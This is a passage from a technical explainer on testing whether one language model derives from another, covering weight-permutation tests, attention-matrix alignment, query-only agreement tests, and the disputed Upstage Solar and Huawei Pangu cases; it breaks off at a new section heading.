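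Models that start from different random weights still have different weights after training. Much of a language model's computation takes place in hidden units, each of which combines a list of incoming numbers into one outgoing number. The seven-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers. Suppose that unit 17 in some layer comes to respond to dates, partly because its random starting weights happened to suit that job. A model trained from different starting weights will probably have nothing similar in position 17, but a fine-tuned copy will have a similar unit there, because fine-tuning adjusts the units where they are.

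In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of the seed in a model's predictions. They gave 10,000 random inputs to an untrained model built like Llama 2, and its predictions on 80% of them came from about 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary. A different seed produced a different set of favoured tokens. During training, the correlation between the model's preferences and those it started with fell to about 0.006, then levelled off slightly above what random numbers would give. Detecting a signal this weak requires thousands of predictions.

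### A permutation test with exact p-values

Knowing that related models are more similar than unrelated ones is not enough, because an investigator also needs to know how similar unrelated models can be. Zhu and colleagues solved this by using shuffled copies of one of the models as the comparison. Their null hypothesis is that the weights of models A and B are independent. The test has four steps:

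1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, for example by the distance between them.
2. Make 99 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order. Every unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing connections, so each copy gives exactly the same outputs as A.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Rank A among the 100 results. If A is the most similar to B, the p-value is 0.01; if it comes 40th, the p-value is 0.40.

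If A and B are independent, the order of A's units is arbitrary, and training was equally likely to produce any of the shuffled copies instead (statisticians call this exchangeability). A is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it comes first exactly 1% of the time. If B derives from A, however, B's units are still in A's order, and shuffling A destroys the match.

The p-value is exact if the random starting weights of A did not favour any position among the hidden units and the training procedure treated all positions alike. Standard methods satisfy both assumptions. A procedure that gave the first unit a higher learning rate than the second would violate the assumption about training. Developers of large language models now rarely use dropout, which switches off random units during training and requires an extended version of the proof.

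The proof requires no assumptions about B except that it has the same architecture. Meta could therefore test a suspected copy of Llama without trusting the supplier's claims about it. The proof also doesn't depend on the training data, so training two models on the same text doesn't make a false link more likely.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and a smaller one would require many more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' faster version pairs each hidden unit in a layer of A with a unit in the same layer of B, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

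r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If every unit's partner is in the same position, r is 1. For two unrelated layers with 11,008 units, r is usually within 0.02 of zero.

Each layer's r gives a p-value, and the p-values for different layers are independent if the models are independent. The researchers combine them with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. A weak match in each of 32 layers can therefore add up to very strong evidence.

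### Results on known families

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the seven-billion-weight Llama architecture, which form 210 pairs. The faster test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. These included the pairs with Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion further tokens. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

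The test also distinguishes generations of a model that share a name. Comparing Meta's original Llama with its Llama 2 gave a p-value of 0.60, which is no evidence of shared weights. Two versions of the chatbot Vicuna were also compared with Llama 2. Version 1.5, which derives from Llama 2, was a clear match, while version 1.1, which derives from the original Llama, had a p-value of 0.16. A test like this could settle whether a developer who declared the right model family had named the wrong generation.

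Zhu and colleagues also ran the test on Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model that had leaked from the company Mistral, and found that it was not independent of Llama 2.

Comparing outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did. Earlier researchers had also rejected the plain distance between weights, because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. With the shuffled copies for comparison, the same distance classified every pair correctly as related or unrelated. Heavy training can move a model far from its parent, but the model still ends up closer to the parent than to the parent's shuffled copies.

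False links should be hardest to avoid between two models that differ only by chance. Zhu and colleagues trained two such models with the seven-billion-weight OLMo architecture, using the same dataset but different starting weights and a different order of data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training. The lowest of the 16 results was 0.027, which is unsurprising among that many. However, the last comparison came after 18 billion tokens, while Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion. The proof for the exact tests also covers longer training, but this control is only a partial check on the activation test described below.

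A p-value is not the probability that the models are unrelated. As in record linkage, the expected number of false matches also depends on the number of candidates. If an investigator could compare one model with all 61,386 base models in Wei and colleagues' network, a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 600 false matches. At a threshold of one in a billion, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 16,000. The faster test can use such a strict threshold and still detect all 69 related pairs. Below some point, smaller p-values add nothing, because a mislabelled file or a mistaken assumption becomes a likelier source of error than chance. Tong and colleagues treat all p-values under about 10⁻²⁰ as equally decisive.

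### Matching activations across architectures

The permutation test can't compare models of different sizes, so it can't be used on most pruned models. Zhu and colleagues' second test compares activations instead of weights. Activations are the numbers that hidden units produce when a model processes text. In most current language models, each hidden unit calculates two such numbers, called the gate and up values, and multiplies them after adjusting the gate value. The researchers ran the same Wikipedia passages through both models and paired the hidden units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values.

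If B derives from A, pairing their units by gate values and pairing them by up values should produce the same matches. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should be nearly independent. The test measures how well the pairings agree, so it works even if the models have different numbers of units or keep them in a different order.

This test gives no exact p-value, because nobody has proved how often the two pairings would agree by chance. For example, independently trained models might develop some units that do the same job, which both pairings would then link. In practice, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so they behaved like p-values. All 69 related pairs again gave results too small to represent.

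This version's main advantage is that it can locate inherited parts. To trace how Meta had pruned Llama 3.1 into Llama 3.2, Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers in the eight-billion-weight original with each of the 28 layers in the three-billion-weight model. They counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches on average across the 896 comparisons.

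Comparing the weights identified a source in the large model for each of the smaller model's 28 layers. The large model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no counterpart, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11. In the first layer, Meta kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, chosen from across the layer.

For the one-billion-weight model, the test found sources for only 13 of the 16 layers. From the sixth layer onwards, the matches fall on every third layer of the large model (9, 12, 15, 18 and 21), then resume at 31 and 32. The three unmatched layers would fit layers 24, 27 and 30, so the test probably missed these links. The other 13 matches still left no doubt about the parent, but a developer who had reused only those three layers might have escaped detection.

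The faster permutation test also works on individual matrices, provided they have the same shape. In the first layer of StripedHyena-7B, some of the matrices that control attention matched Mistral-7B's, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Two of the matrices that feed the hidden units showed no match, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. A single score for the whole model would have obscured this difference, as it would for Naver's model, with its borrowed encoder.

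Hidden units in older models such as GPT-2 don't have separate gate and up values. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small network that does have them to imitate one of the model's layers, and ran the test on that network. The result was about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, which still linked the two. It was 0.36 for GPT-2 and OpenAI's earlier GPT, which are unrelated.

### Aligning and comparing attention matrices

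*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. The method must first match A's internal dimensions to B's. It does this with the embedding matrix, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension.

1. Keep only the rows for tokens that both models have.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every column of A's matrix and every column of B's, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, ignoring signs. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly.
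3. Put A's query and key matrices in the corresponding order, reversing the sign of any dimension whose partner points the opposite way.
4. Compare each matrix with its counterpart in B by centered kernel alignment (CKA), and average the results over all layers.

If the models have different numbers of layers, the method also pairs the layers that match best. CKA compares the internal patterns of two matrices, X and Y. It first calculates K = XXᵀ, a table of how similar each row of X is to every other row, and makes the same table for Y. It then measures how closely the two tables agree:

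CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K_X, K_Y) / √(HSIC(K_X, K_X) × HSIC(K_Y, K_Y)),

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far two tables rise and fall together. The formula resembles an ordinary correlation. The rows of X and Y have to correspond, which is why the method pairs the dimensions first, but the columns can be in any order and even differ in number.

Standard CKA makes unrelated matrices look more similar than they are. Zeng and colleagues use a version that corrects for this. For fine-tuned models, the correction increased the average gap between related and unrelated pairs from 18 standard deviations to 356.

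The tests covered 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding support for images or sound, and "upcycling", which builds a larger model from copies of a smaller one's layers. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a single Nvidia 3090, a graphics card made for home computers. The two models' vocabularies need to share only about 100 tokens, so a new vocabulary rarely prevents a comparison.

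On a scale where identical models score 100, the highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5. Most fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored above 99. Zeng and colleagues report the scores of heavily altered models in standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. On the original scale, these convert to about 38 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and about 4 for Meta's pruned one-billion-weight Llama, the weakest true match.

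The separation was therefore perfect, but narrow for that model. A threshold of 3 gives no errors on these 150 pairs, but a threshold of 5 misses a link. An investigator who had set the threshold in advance using only fine-tuned models would probably have set it far too high for pruned ones.

### What no false matches in 90 pairs can prove

As with Cisco's test, a sample without false matches doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a test's true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in 90 independent pairs is (1 − p)⁹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

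(1 − p)⁹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.3%.

The real rate may well be far lower, but the count alone can't show it.

Even 3.3% is optimistic, because the 90 pairs aren't independent. Zeng and colleagues paired models of similar size, ten with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion, so each model appears in nine pairs. If each model could appear only once, there would be ten pairs, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of 26%. The wide gap between the scores of most related pairs and those of unrelated pairs suggests a much lower rate, but only if the next unrelated pair resembles those already tested.

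The same arithmetic applies to missed links. A test that found all 60 related pairs could still miss up to about 5% of such pairs, and a test that found all ten pruned models could still miss up to 26% of pruned models.

Zhu and colleagues' permutation test avoids this problem. Its false positive rate follows from a proof about how the developer trained one of the models, not from a sample of model pairs, so it can support a claimed false positive rate of one in a billion, which AWM's evidence can't. However, AWM can compare models of different sizes. An investigator who has two models with the same architecture should run the permutation test first and use AWM as a check.

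### Earlier and alternative fingerprints

Two older methods served as baselines for much of this work. HuRef, from 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices together and compares the products. REEF, from 2025, uses CKA to compare two models' activations on the same text. When Zeng and colleagues set thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, HuRef found 87% of the 60 related pairs and REEF found 30%. HuRef did worst on pairs related by continued pretraining, finding half of them.

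Unrelated models often looked alike under REEF. Its average score for unrelated pairs was over 40 out of 100, and some pairs scored more than 95. Models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways, whoever trained them.

Unrelated models can also share features in their weights. Most layers in a language model add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the two matrices that produce this correction to get a square matrix. Training pushes this matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This happens in every trained model of this type, so it carries no information about ancestry. A score based on this feature alone separated related from unrelated pairs of models no better than guessing.

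They therefore subtract the shared part and keep the remainder,

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. They then compare the remainders layer by layer with cosine similarity. In tests on small models built like GPT-2, the subtraction reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Related models still scored at least 0.855, even with 70% of their weights set to zero.

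In tests on public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base and Code Llama scored 0.336. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven unrelated models scored below 0.00005, but their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. The error makes little practical difference, since Code Llama's score is still about 800 times OpenLLaMA's.

Their way of calculating a p-value is a bigger limitation. It ranks the suspect against known unrelated models, so with seven of those the p-value can't be lower than 1/8. They also point out that several descendants of one base model count as a single observation, because their starting points aren't independent. The method only works on models with the same number of layers and the same internal width, which rules out most pruned models.

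SeedPrints tests for derivation using the seed's weak influence on predictions. It feeds random inputs to both models, selects the outputs that both score lowest, and checks whether the two models' scores for these outputs are more correlated than random numbers would be. Tong and colleagues trained four small models on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The test linked each model to its own untrained version and to none of the others it was compared with.

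They then took a model trained on web text and trained it further on computer code. SeedPrints recognised the resulting child model, but REEF, both versions of HuRef and a fourth method scored it below the cut-off of 0.8. A lower cut-off would have worked for one version of HuRef, which gave the child 0.12 and an unrelated model with the same further training 0.03. It would not have helped REEF, which scored the unrelated model slightly higher than the child.

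On larger models, SeedPrints' signal weakens with training. A Llama 2 fine-tune with 5 million tokens of extra training had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴¹. Code Llama, with 500 billion tokens of extra training, had a p-value of 0.002, not far below the test's threshold of 0.01. The permutation test's p-value for Llama 2 and Code Llama was too small to represent. SeedPrints' p-values also depend on the assumption that unrelated models behave like random numbers, which is supported by experiments but hasn't been proven.

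Spectral methods compare singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) describes two of these methods. GhostSpec uses the singular values of combined attention matrices, and SELF adds eigenvalues, a related set of numbers. Both are meant to identify a particular source model after someone has modified it.

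Chen and colleagues' own score, called Trace, is simpler. It compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer in the two models. In a test of more than 110 pairs, those with a common base scored close to 1. But pairs of different-sized models from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, also scored higher than pairs from different companies. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model averaged 0.479, between the same-series and different-company averages.

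Trace therefore responds to a shared training recipe as well as to shared weights. AWM scores models from the same series as low as unrelated ones, which Chen and colleagues consider a flaw. When testing for derivation, however, that low score is correct if the developer trained each size separately. A high Trace score may justify a closer look at a company's models, but it can't establish that one model inherited weights from another.

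A second measure from the same researchers compares the directions in which the matrices stretch their input most. It helps show how far a model has moved from a known base. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on a tenth of a small instruction dataset scored 0.976 against its base. A version fine-tuned on the whole dataset scored 0.889, and Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 0.814.

| Method | What it compares | Heavy changes it withstood | Main limitation |
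|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test (Zhu and colleagues) | Positions of matching hidden units | 750 billion further tokens | Same architecture only |
| Activation matching (Zhu and colleagues) | Two separate pairings of hidden units | 750 billion further tokens; pruning from 8 to 1 billion weights | No exact p-value |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | Query and key matrices | 5.5 trillion further tokens; pruning from 8 to 1 billion weights | False positive rate known only from a small sample |
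| Residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Products of matrices within a layer, minus the part all models share | Code Llama's 500 billion further tokens | Same depth and width only |
| SeedPrints (Tong and colleagues) | Preferences on random inputs | 500 billion further tokens, narrowly | Weak signal after long training |
| Trace (Chen and colleagues) | Size of the weights in each layer | Developers' own post-training; pruning and merging | Also responds to a shared recipe |

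### Questions that weights can't answer

Matching weights, like matching records, don't show which of two models came first or whether both derive from a third. Settling either question requires dates or comparisons with other models in the family.

A match also doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use the earlier model. Cursor's Composer 2 should match Kimi K2.5 closely, and the match would look the same whether or not Cursor had a licence. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is not a legal determination and recommend combining it with release records and human review.

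Comparing weights also doesn't reveal distillation unless the student reused its teacher's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distilled students agreed with their teachers' predictions more often than independent models did, but their weights scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues found that DistilGPT2 did match GPT-2, whose weights its developer had reused.

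Someone who disguises a copied model can defeat some of these tests, although researchers designed several to resist known disguises. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence against derivation than a positive result is for it.

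## Avoiding false matches in weight comparisons

A weight comparison can make unrelated models look related. Sound tests reduce this risk by measuring how similar unrelated models tend to be. In two public disputes, one over a Korean model and one over a Chinese model, the accusers relied on a high similarity score without enough evidence of how high unrelated models would score.

### The accusation against Upstage

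On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in South Korea's national AI programme, and the first evaluation was four days away. Using another company's base model would have broken the programme's "from scratch" rule. Naver Cloud left the competition over the same rule two weeks later.

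Ko compared the normalisation weights of Solar and GLM. At several points in each layer, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size, then multiplies each one by its own normalisation weight. Both models have 4,096 of these weights at each point. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko cited a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. Sionic AI's later re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original figure as a cosine similarity of 0.99.

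Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded at a briefing the next day. According to Digital Today, he showed training logs and checkpoints and argued that high cosine similarity between normalisation weights is normal for independent models.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of Solar and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But the small size of the part Ko compared is no evidence about the rest. Kim also pointed out that Solar's tokenizer shares only about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens (41%) with the other model's, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This is evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can give a copied model a new one. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, replaced the tokenizer of a small Qwen model, trained the model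 on 12 billion tokens, and could still link it to the original.

Ko apologised on 3 January, saying the model's national importance had seemed to justify going public before further internal checks and cross-verification. The dispute ended in three days, but Yoo (2026) argues in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that it left open how to manage scrutiny of national AI projects.

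### Why unrelated models scored so high

Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so nearly every product is positive, whichever models the weights come from. Two short vectors show the effect:

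a = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2)
b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2)

The products are 0.64, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.44, which add up to 4.00. Each vector's squared length is 4.16, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.16, or about 0.96. Yet the two patterns are unrelated, because b is high in half the positions where a is high and low in the other half.

Both vectors have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves

a′ = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2)
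b′ = (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

The products are now 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero. Cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean is the Pearson correlation, so the correlation is 0. The earlier cosine similarity of 0.96 came entirely from the means. If b were high exactly where a was low, the correlation would be −1, but the cosine similarity before subtraction would still be 0.92.

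If two sets of weights have the same spread relative to their means, the two measures are related by

cos = (1 + r × c²) / (1 + c²),

where r is the correlation and c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With no correlation at all, a spread of 23% of the mean gives a cosine similarity of 0.95, and a spread of 10% gives 0.99. Unrelated models therefore look more alike the less their normalisation weights vary.

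Sionic AI compared four models in its re-analysis. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE independently of the others.

| Pair | Known relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |

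Phi has a higher cosine similarity with GLM than Solar does, so this evidence against Upstage, which made Solar, would also implicate Microsoft, which made Phi. Solar's correlation with GLM is in the same range as those of the unrelated models. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers usually have a correlation within about 0.03 of zero.

The company also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had started from GLM, layers in the same position should match better than layers in different positions. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for the others, and the correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. Solar's weights average about 0.3 to 0.4, while GLM's average about 1.0. Cosine similarity ignores this difference because it compares only the vectors' directions.

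Over 90% of INTELLECT-3's normalisation weights in the first three layers had changed during fine-tuning, so the perfect correlation persisted through some training. The match would be weaker evidence if the developer had frozen those weights. It also shows that a tiny share of a model's weights can be enough to reveal a link. Ko chose the wrong measure, and a single comparison with Phi would have exposed the mistake.

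However, a correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar is independent. INTELLECT-3 is only one derived model, and much heavier training might weaken the match between a derived model and its original. Someone who had copied a model could also deliberately alter the normalisation weights, since there are so few of them. Sionic AI itself concludes that these weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another. The training records were better evidence in Upstage's favour, although a determined developer can fabricate such records.

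### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Six months earlier, a group calling itself HonestAGI had accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had instead upcycled Qwen into a larger model.

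Their measure works as follows:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output).
2. For each type of matrix, list these standard deviations in layer order.
3. Subtract each list's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter list to match the longer.
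4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists for each type of matrix, and average the four results.

The correlations for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

This comparison avoids Ko's mistake because it subtracts the mean and leaves out normalisation weights, which Yoon and colleagues considered too easy to manipulate. But it reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers for each type of matrix and discards the position of every weight within its matrix. If the weights of two models both become more spread out towards the later layers, the models will score highly even if no individual weights match, because subtracting the mean doesn't remove a shared trend.

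The other models' scores suggest that such trends are common, since unrelated pairs would otherwise average close to zero. Pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, close to Pangu's 0.927. Some of these pairs were models of different sizes, which may have shared a training recipe but no weights.

Later tests support this. Chen and colleagues found that the measure's scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from one series. When Zeng and colleagues included the measure in their tests of AWM, it found 75% of the related pairs overall at a 1% false positive rate, with 80% of the upcycled models but only 30% of those with long continued pretraining. So the measure does carry information about ancestry, and a true link would often produce a high score for an upcycled model. These results make 0.927 weaker evidence than it first seemed, but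 they don't show that the match was false.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). A statement like this, unlike logs or checkpoints, contains no evidence that outsiders can check.

The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reports still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei acknowledged that it had used other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can run newly trained weights with someone else's code. Upstage had similarly used parts of Hugging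 Face's open-source code to make Solar easier to run, and later corrected the wording of the licence credit.

Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they suggested possible fabrication in Huawei's technical report and speculated about the company's motives. Someone has since deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder reports that an archived copy exists.

Pangu's origin remains unsettled. Zhang lists it as "of unclear origin", separate from both the known derivatives and the independently developed models. Both sets of weights are public, so an outside investigator could run a stronger test, such as AWM.

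### Scores that depend on the chosen text

REEF is one of two methods that Sionic AI suggested as more robust for a follow-up study of Solar. But its score depends partly on which text the investigator runs through the two models being compared. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) used REEF to compare Llama 2 with seven unrelated models on 200 samples from each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Lowest score | Highest score |
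|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 | 0.68 |

REEF gave Llama 2 and Pythia a similarity score of 0.23 using TruthfulQA and 0.68 using SST2, although neither model had changed. An accuser could therefore try several datasets and report only the highest score. A score of 0.68 is still well below the 0.93 or more that REEF gave Llama 2's known derivatives, but some of the unrelated pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested scored above 0.95.

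A dishonest accuser can create inputs that make unrelated models look alike, instead of choosing among existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues did this to a version of HuRef that needs input text as well as the models' weights. They started with random sequences of tokens, kept those that made Llama 2 and an unrelated Qwen model look most alike, and combined and altered them to make new ones. After 100 rounds, the measured similarity rose from 28% to 95%.

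Methods that use only the weights avoid this problem. An investigator who needs a method that uses text, such as the activation test of Zhu and colleagues, can choose the text before seeing any scores and run the same text through models known to be unrelated.

### Checking a match before publishing it

An investigator who finds a high similarity score should first run the same comparison on control pairs, some known to be related and others known to be unrelated. The related pairs should involve the kind of change alleged. For Pangu, that means models that were upcycled and then trained for a very long time, because a lightly fine-tuned model would make the test look more sensitive than it is. Apart from their weights, the unrelated pairs should resemble the suspected pair in every way, including architecture, size and, if possible, training data.

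Zhang trained four small models as controls, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. The test linked only the models that had started from the same weights. Some attention matrices showed similar patterns even in models with different starting weights, which is another reason to be cautious about such similarities.

A high score supports a match only if many independent pairs of unrelated models all score clearly lower. A single unrelated pair with an equally high score is enough to discredit the match, as a comparison with Phi did for Solar.

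The investigator should decide in advance which weights and layers to compare, which measure to use, and what threshold counts as a match. If they try 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the comparison that matched would hide how likely a false match was.

Thresholds are also easy to fit to the data. Zhang and colleagues chose their method's threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%, on the same benchmark they used to report that accuracy. The choice made little difference, as nearby thresholds also gave over 99%, but 99.6% still slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Zhang instead took the threshold from a theoretical limit on the p-value, without adjusting it to known pairs.

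A second method helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Solar and GLM have another set of normalisation weights in each layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two models. This would have added little support to Ko's claim, because the same shared average would have inflated both scores. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues supported their claim about Pangu by comparing the spread of weights in other parts of the models, but those spreads may also follow shared trends. Matching individual hidden units or examining the training records would have been a more independent check.

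Finally, the investigator should give the developer a chance to reply before publishing. Upstage produced its logs and checkpoints within a day, so Ko could probably have seen them before publishing by asking. The investigator should save dated copies of the files before contacting the developer. They should then send the comparison, its controls and the code, and ask for specific records, such as early checkpoints, and for an explanation of any leftover copyright notice.

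A bare denial or no answer from the developer doesn't change the strength of the match. The investigator can still publish the similarity and the control results without calling the similarity copying. Zhang says the method can provide evidence of possible copying but isn't meant for direct accusations.

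## Testing a model that can only be queried

Companies offer most commercial models only through an app or an API, so an investigator usually can't compare their weights. The investigator can instead send the same prompts to the suspect model and a candidate parent and see how often the answers match. A fine-tuned model tends to keep many of its parent's preferences. As with weights, the investigator needs to know how much agreement is normal between unrelated models.

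A model's answers contain less evidence of its origin than its weights do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, attribute this to the non-linear functions in a network, which can turn different inputs into nearly the same output and so discard information about the weights. Their method, ZeroPrint, swaps words in a prompt for others of similar meaning and measures how much the answers change. They prove that, for one simplified unit of a network, this sensitivity carries more than four times as much information about the weight as the output does. The proof doesn't show how well the method works on a whole language model.

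### Comparing next words with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, estimate normal agreement from control models. These resemble the candidate parent in language and purpose but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. The test has four steps:

1. Write a few hundred to a few thousand unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
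2. Ask every model for its most likely next token.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate give the same token, and the same share μᵢ for the suspect and each control.
4. Test whether μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

The last step uses a standard test for comparing two proportions,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T),

where T is the number of prompts and p is the average of the two shares. Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate 45% of the time and with the closest control 38% of the time. Then z is about 3.2, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000.

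Each control adds a comparison that could go wrong by chance, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any comparison fails, the test reports no link. If there are several candidates, the investigator takes the one that agrees most with the suspect and compares it with all the other candidates as well as the controls.

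The correction limits only errors that come from the choice of prompts. With it, the chance of wrongly declaring the candidate closer than all the controls is at most 5%, but a candidate can really be closer without being the parent. Nikolić and colleagues could only find out by experiment how often this happens.

They tested over 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion weights. One group consisted of 100 fine-tunes of ten well-known models. The other had smaller models, 383 with a parent among 57 base models and 148 with no known parent. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links that the test reported were true, and it found 80–90% of the true links. The results with fewer prompts show how the two rates trade off:

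| Prompts | Precision, larger models | True links found | Precision, smaller models | True links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises, even though more data normally makes a statistical test more reliable. With few prompts, only strong similarities are significant, and most of those come from derivation, but adding prompts makes weaker similarities significant too. Among the smaller base models, two sizes of GPT-2 gave the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of base models.

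Choosing controls poorly does more damage. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and programming models. Two programming models will agree more with each other than with general ones, so a test of a programming model needs other programming models as controls.

Even ten reasonable controls can be the wrong ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried the test on two versions of Pythia-1.4B, a research model. EleutherAI trained the versions independently, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed.

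| Compared with Pythia-1.4B | True relation | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tune | Derived | 82% |
| Version trained without duplicates | Independent | 80% |
| Second fine-tune | Derived | 77% |
| Ten control models | Independent | 49–65% |

The independent version agreed with Pythia-1.4B more often than a real fine-tune did, and the test would have falsely linked the two with a p-value of about 0.00001. Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pile as prompts, which may have increased the agreement between two models trained on it. Still, the controls should include a model trained on similar data if possible, as in weight comparisons.

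### Returning a set of candidates

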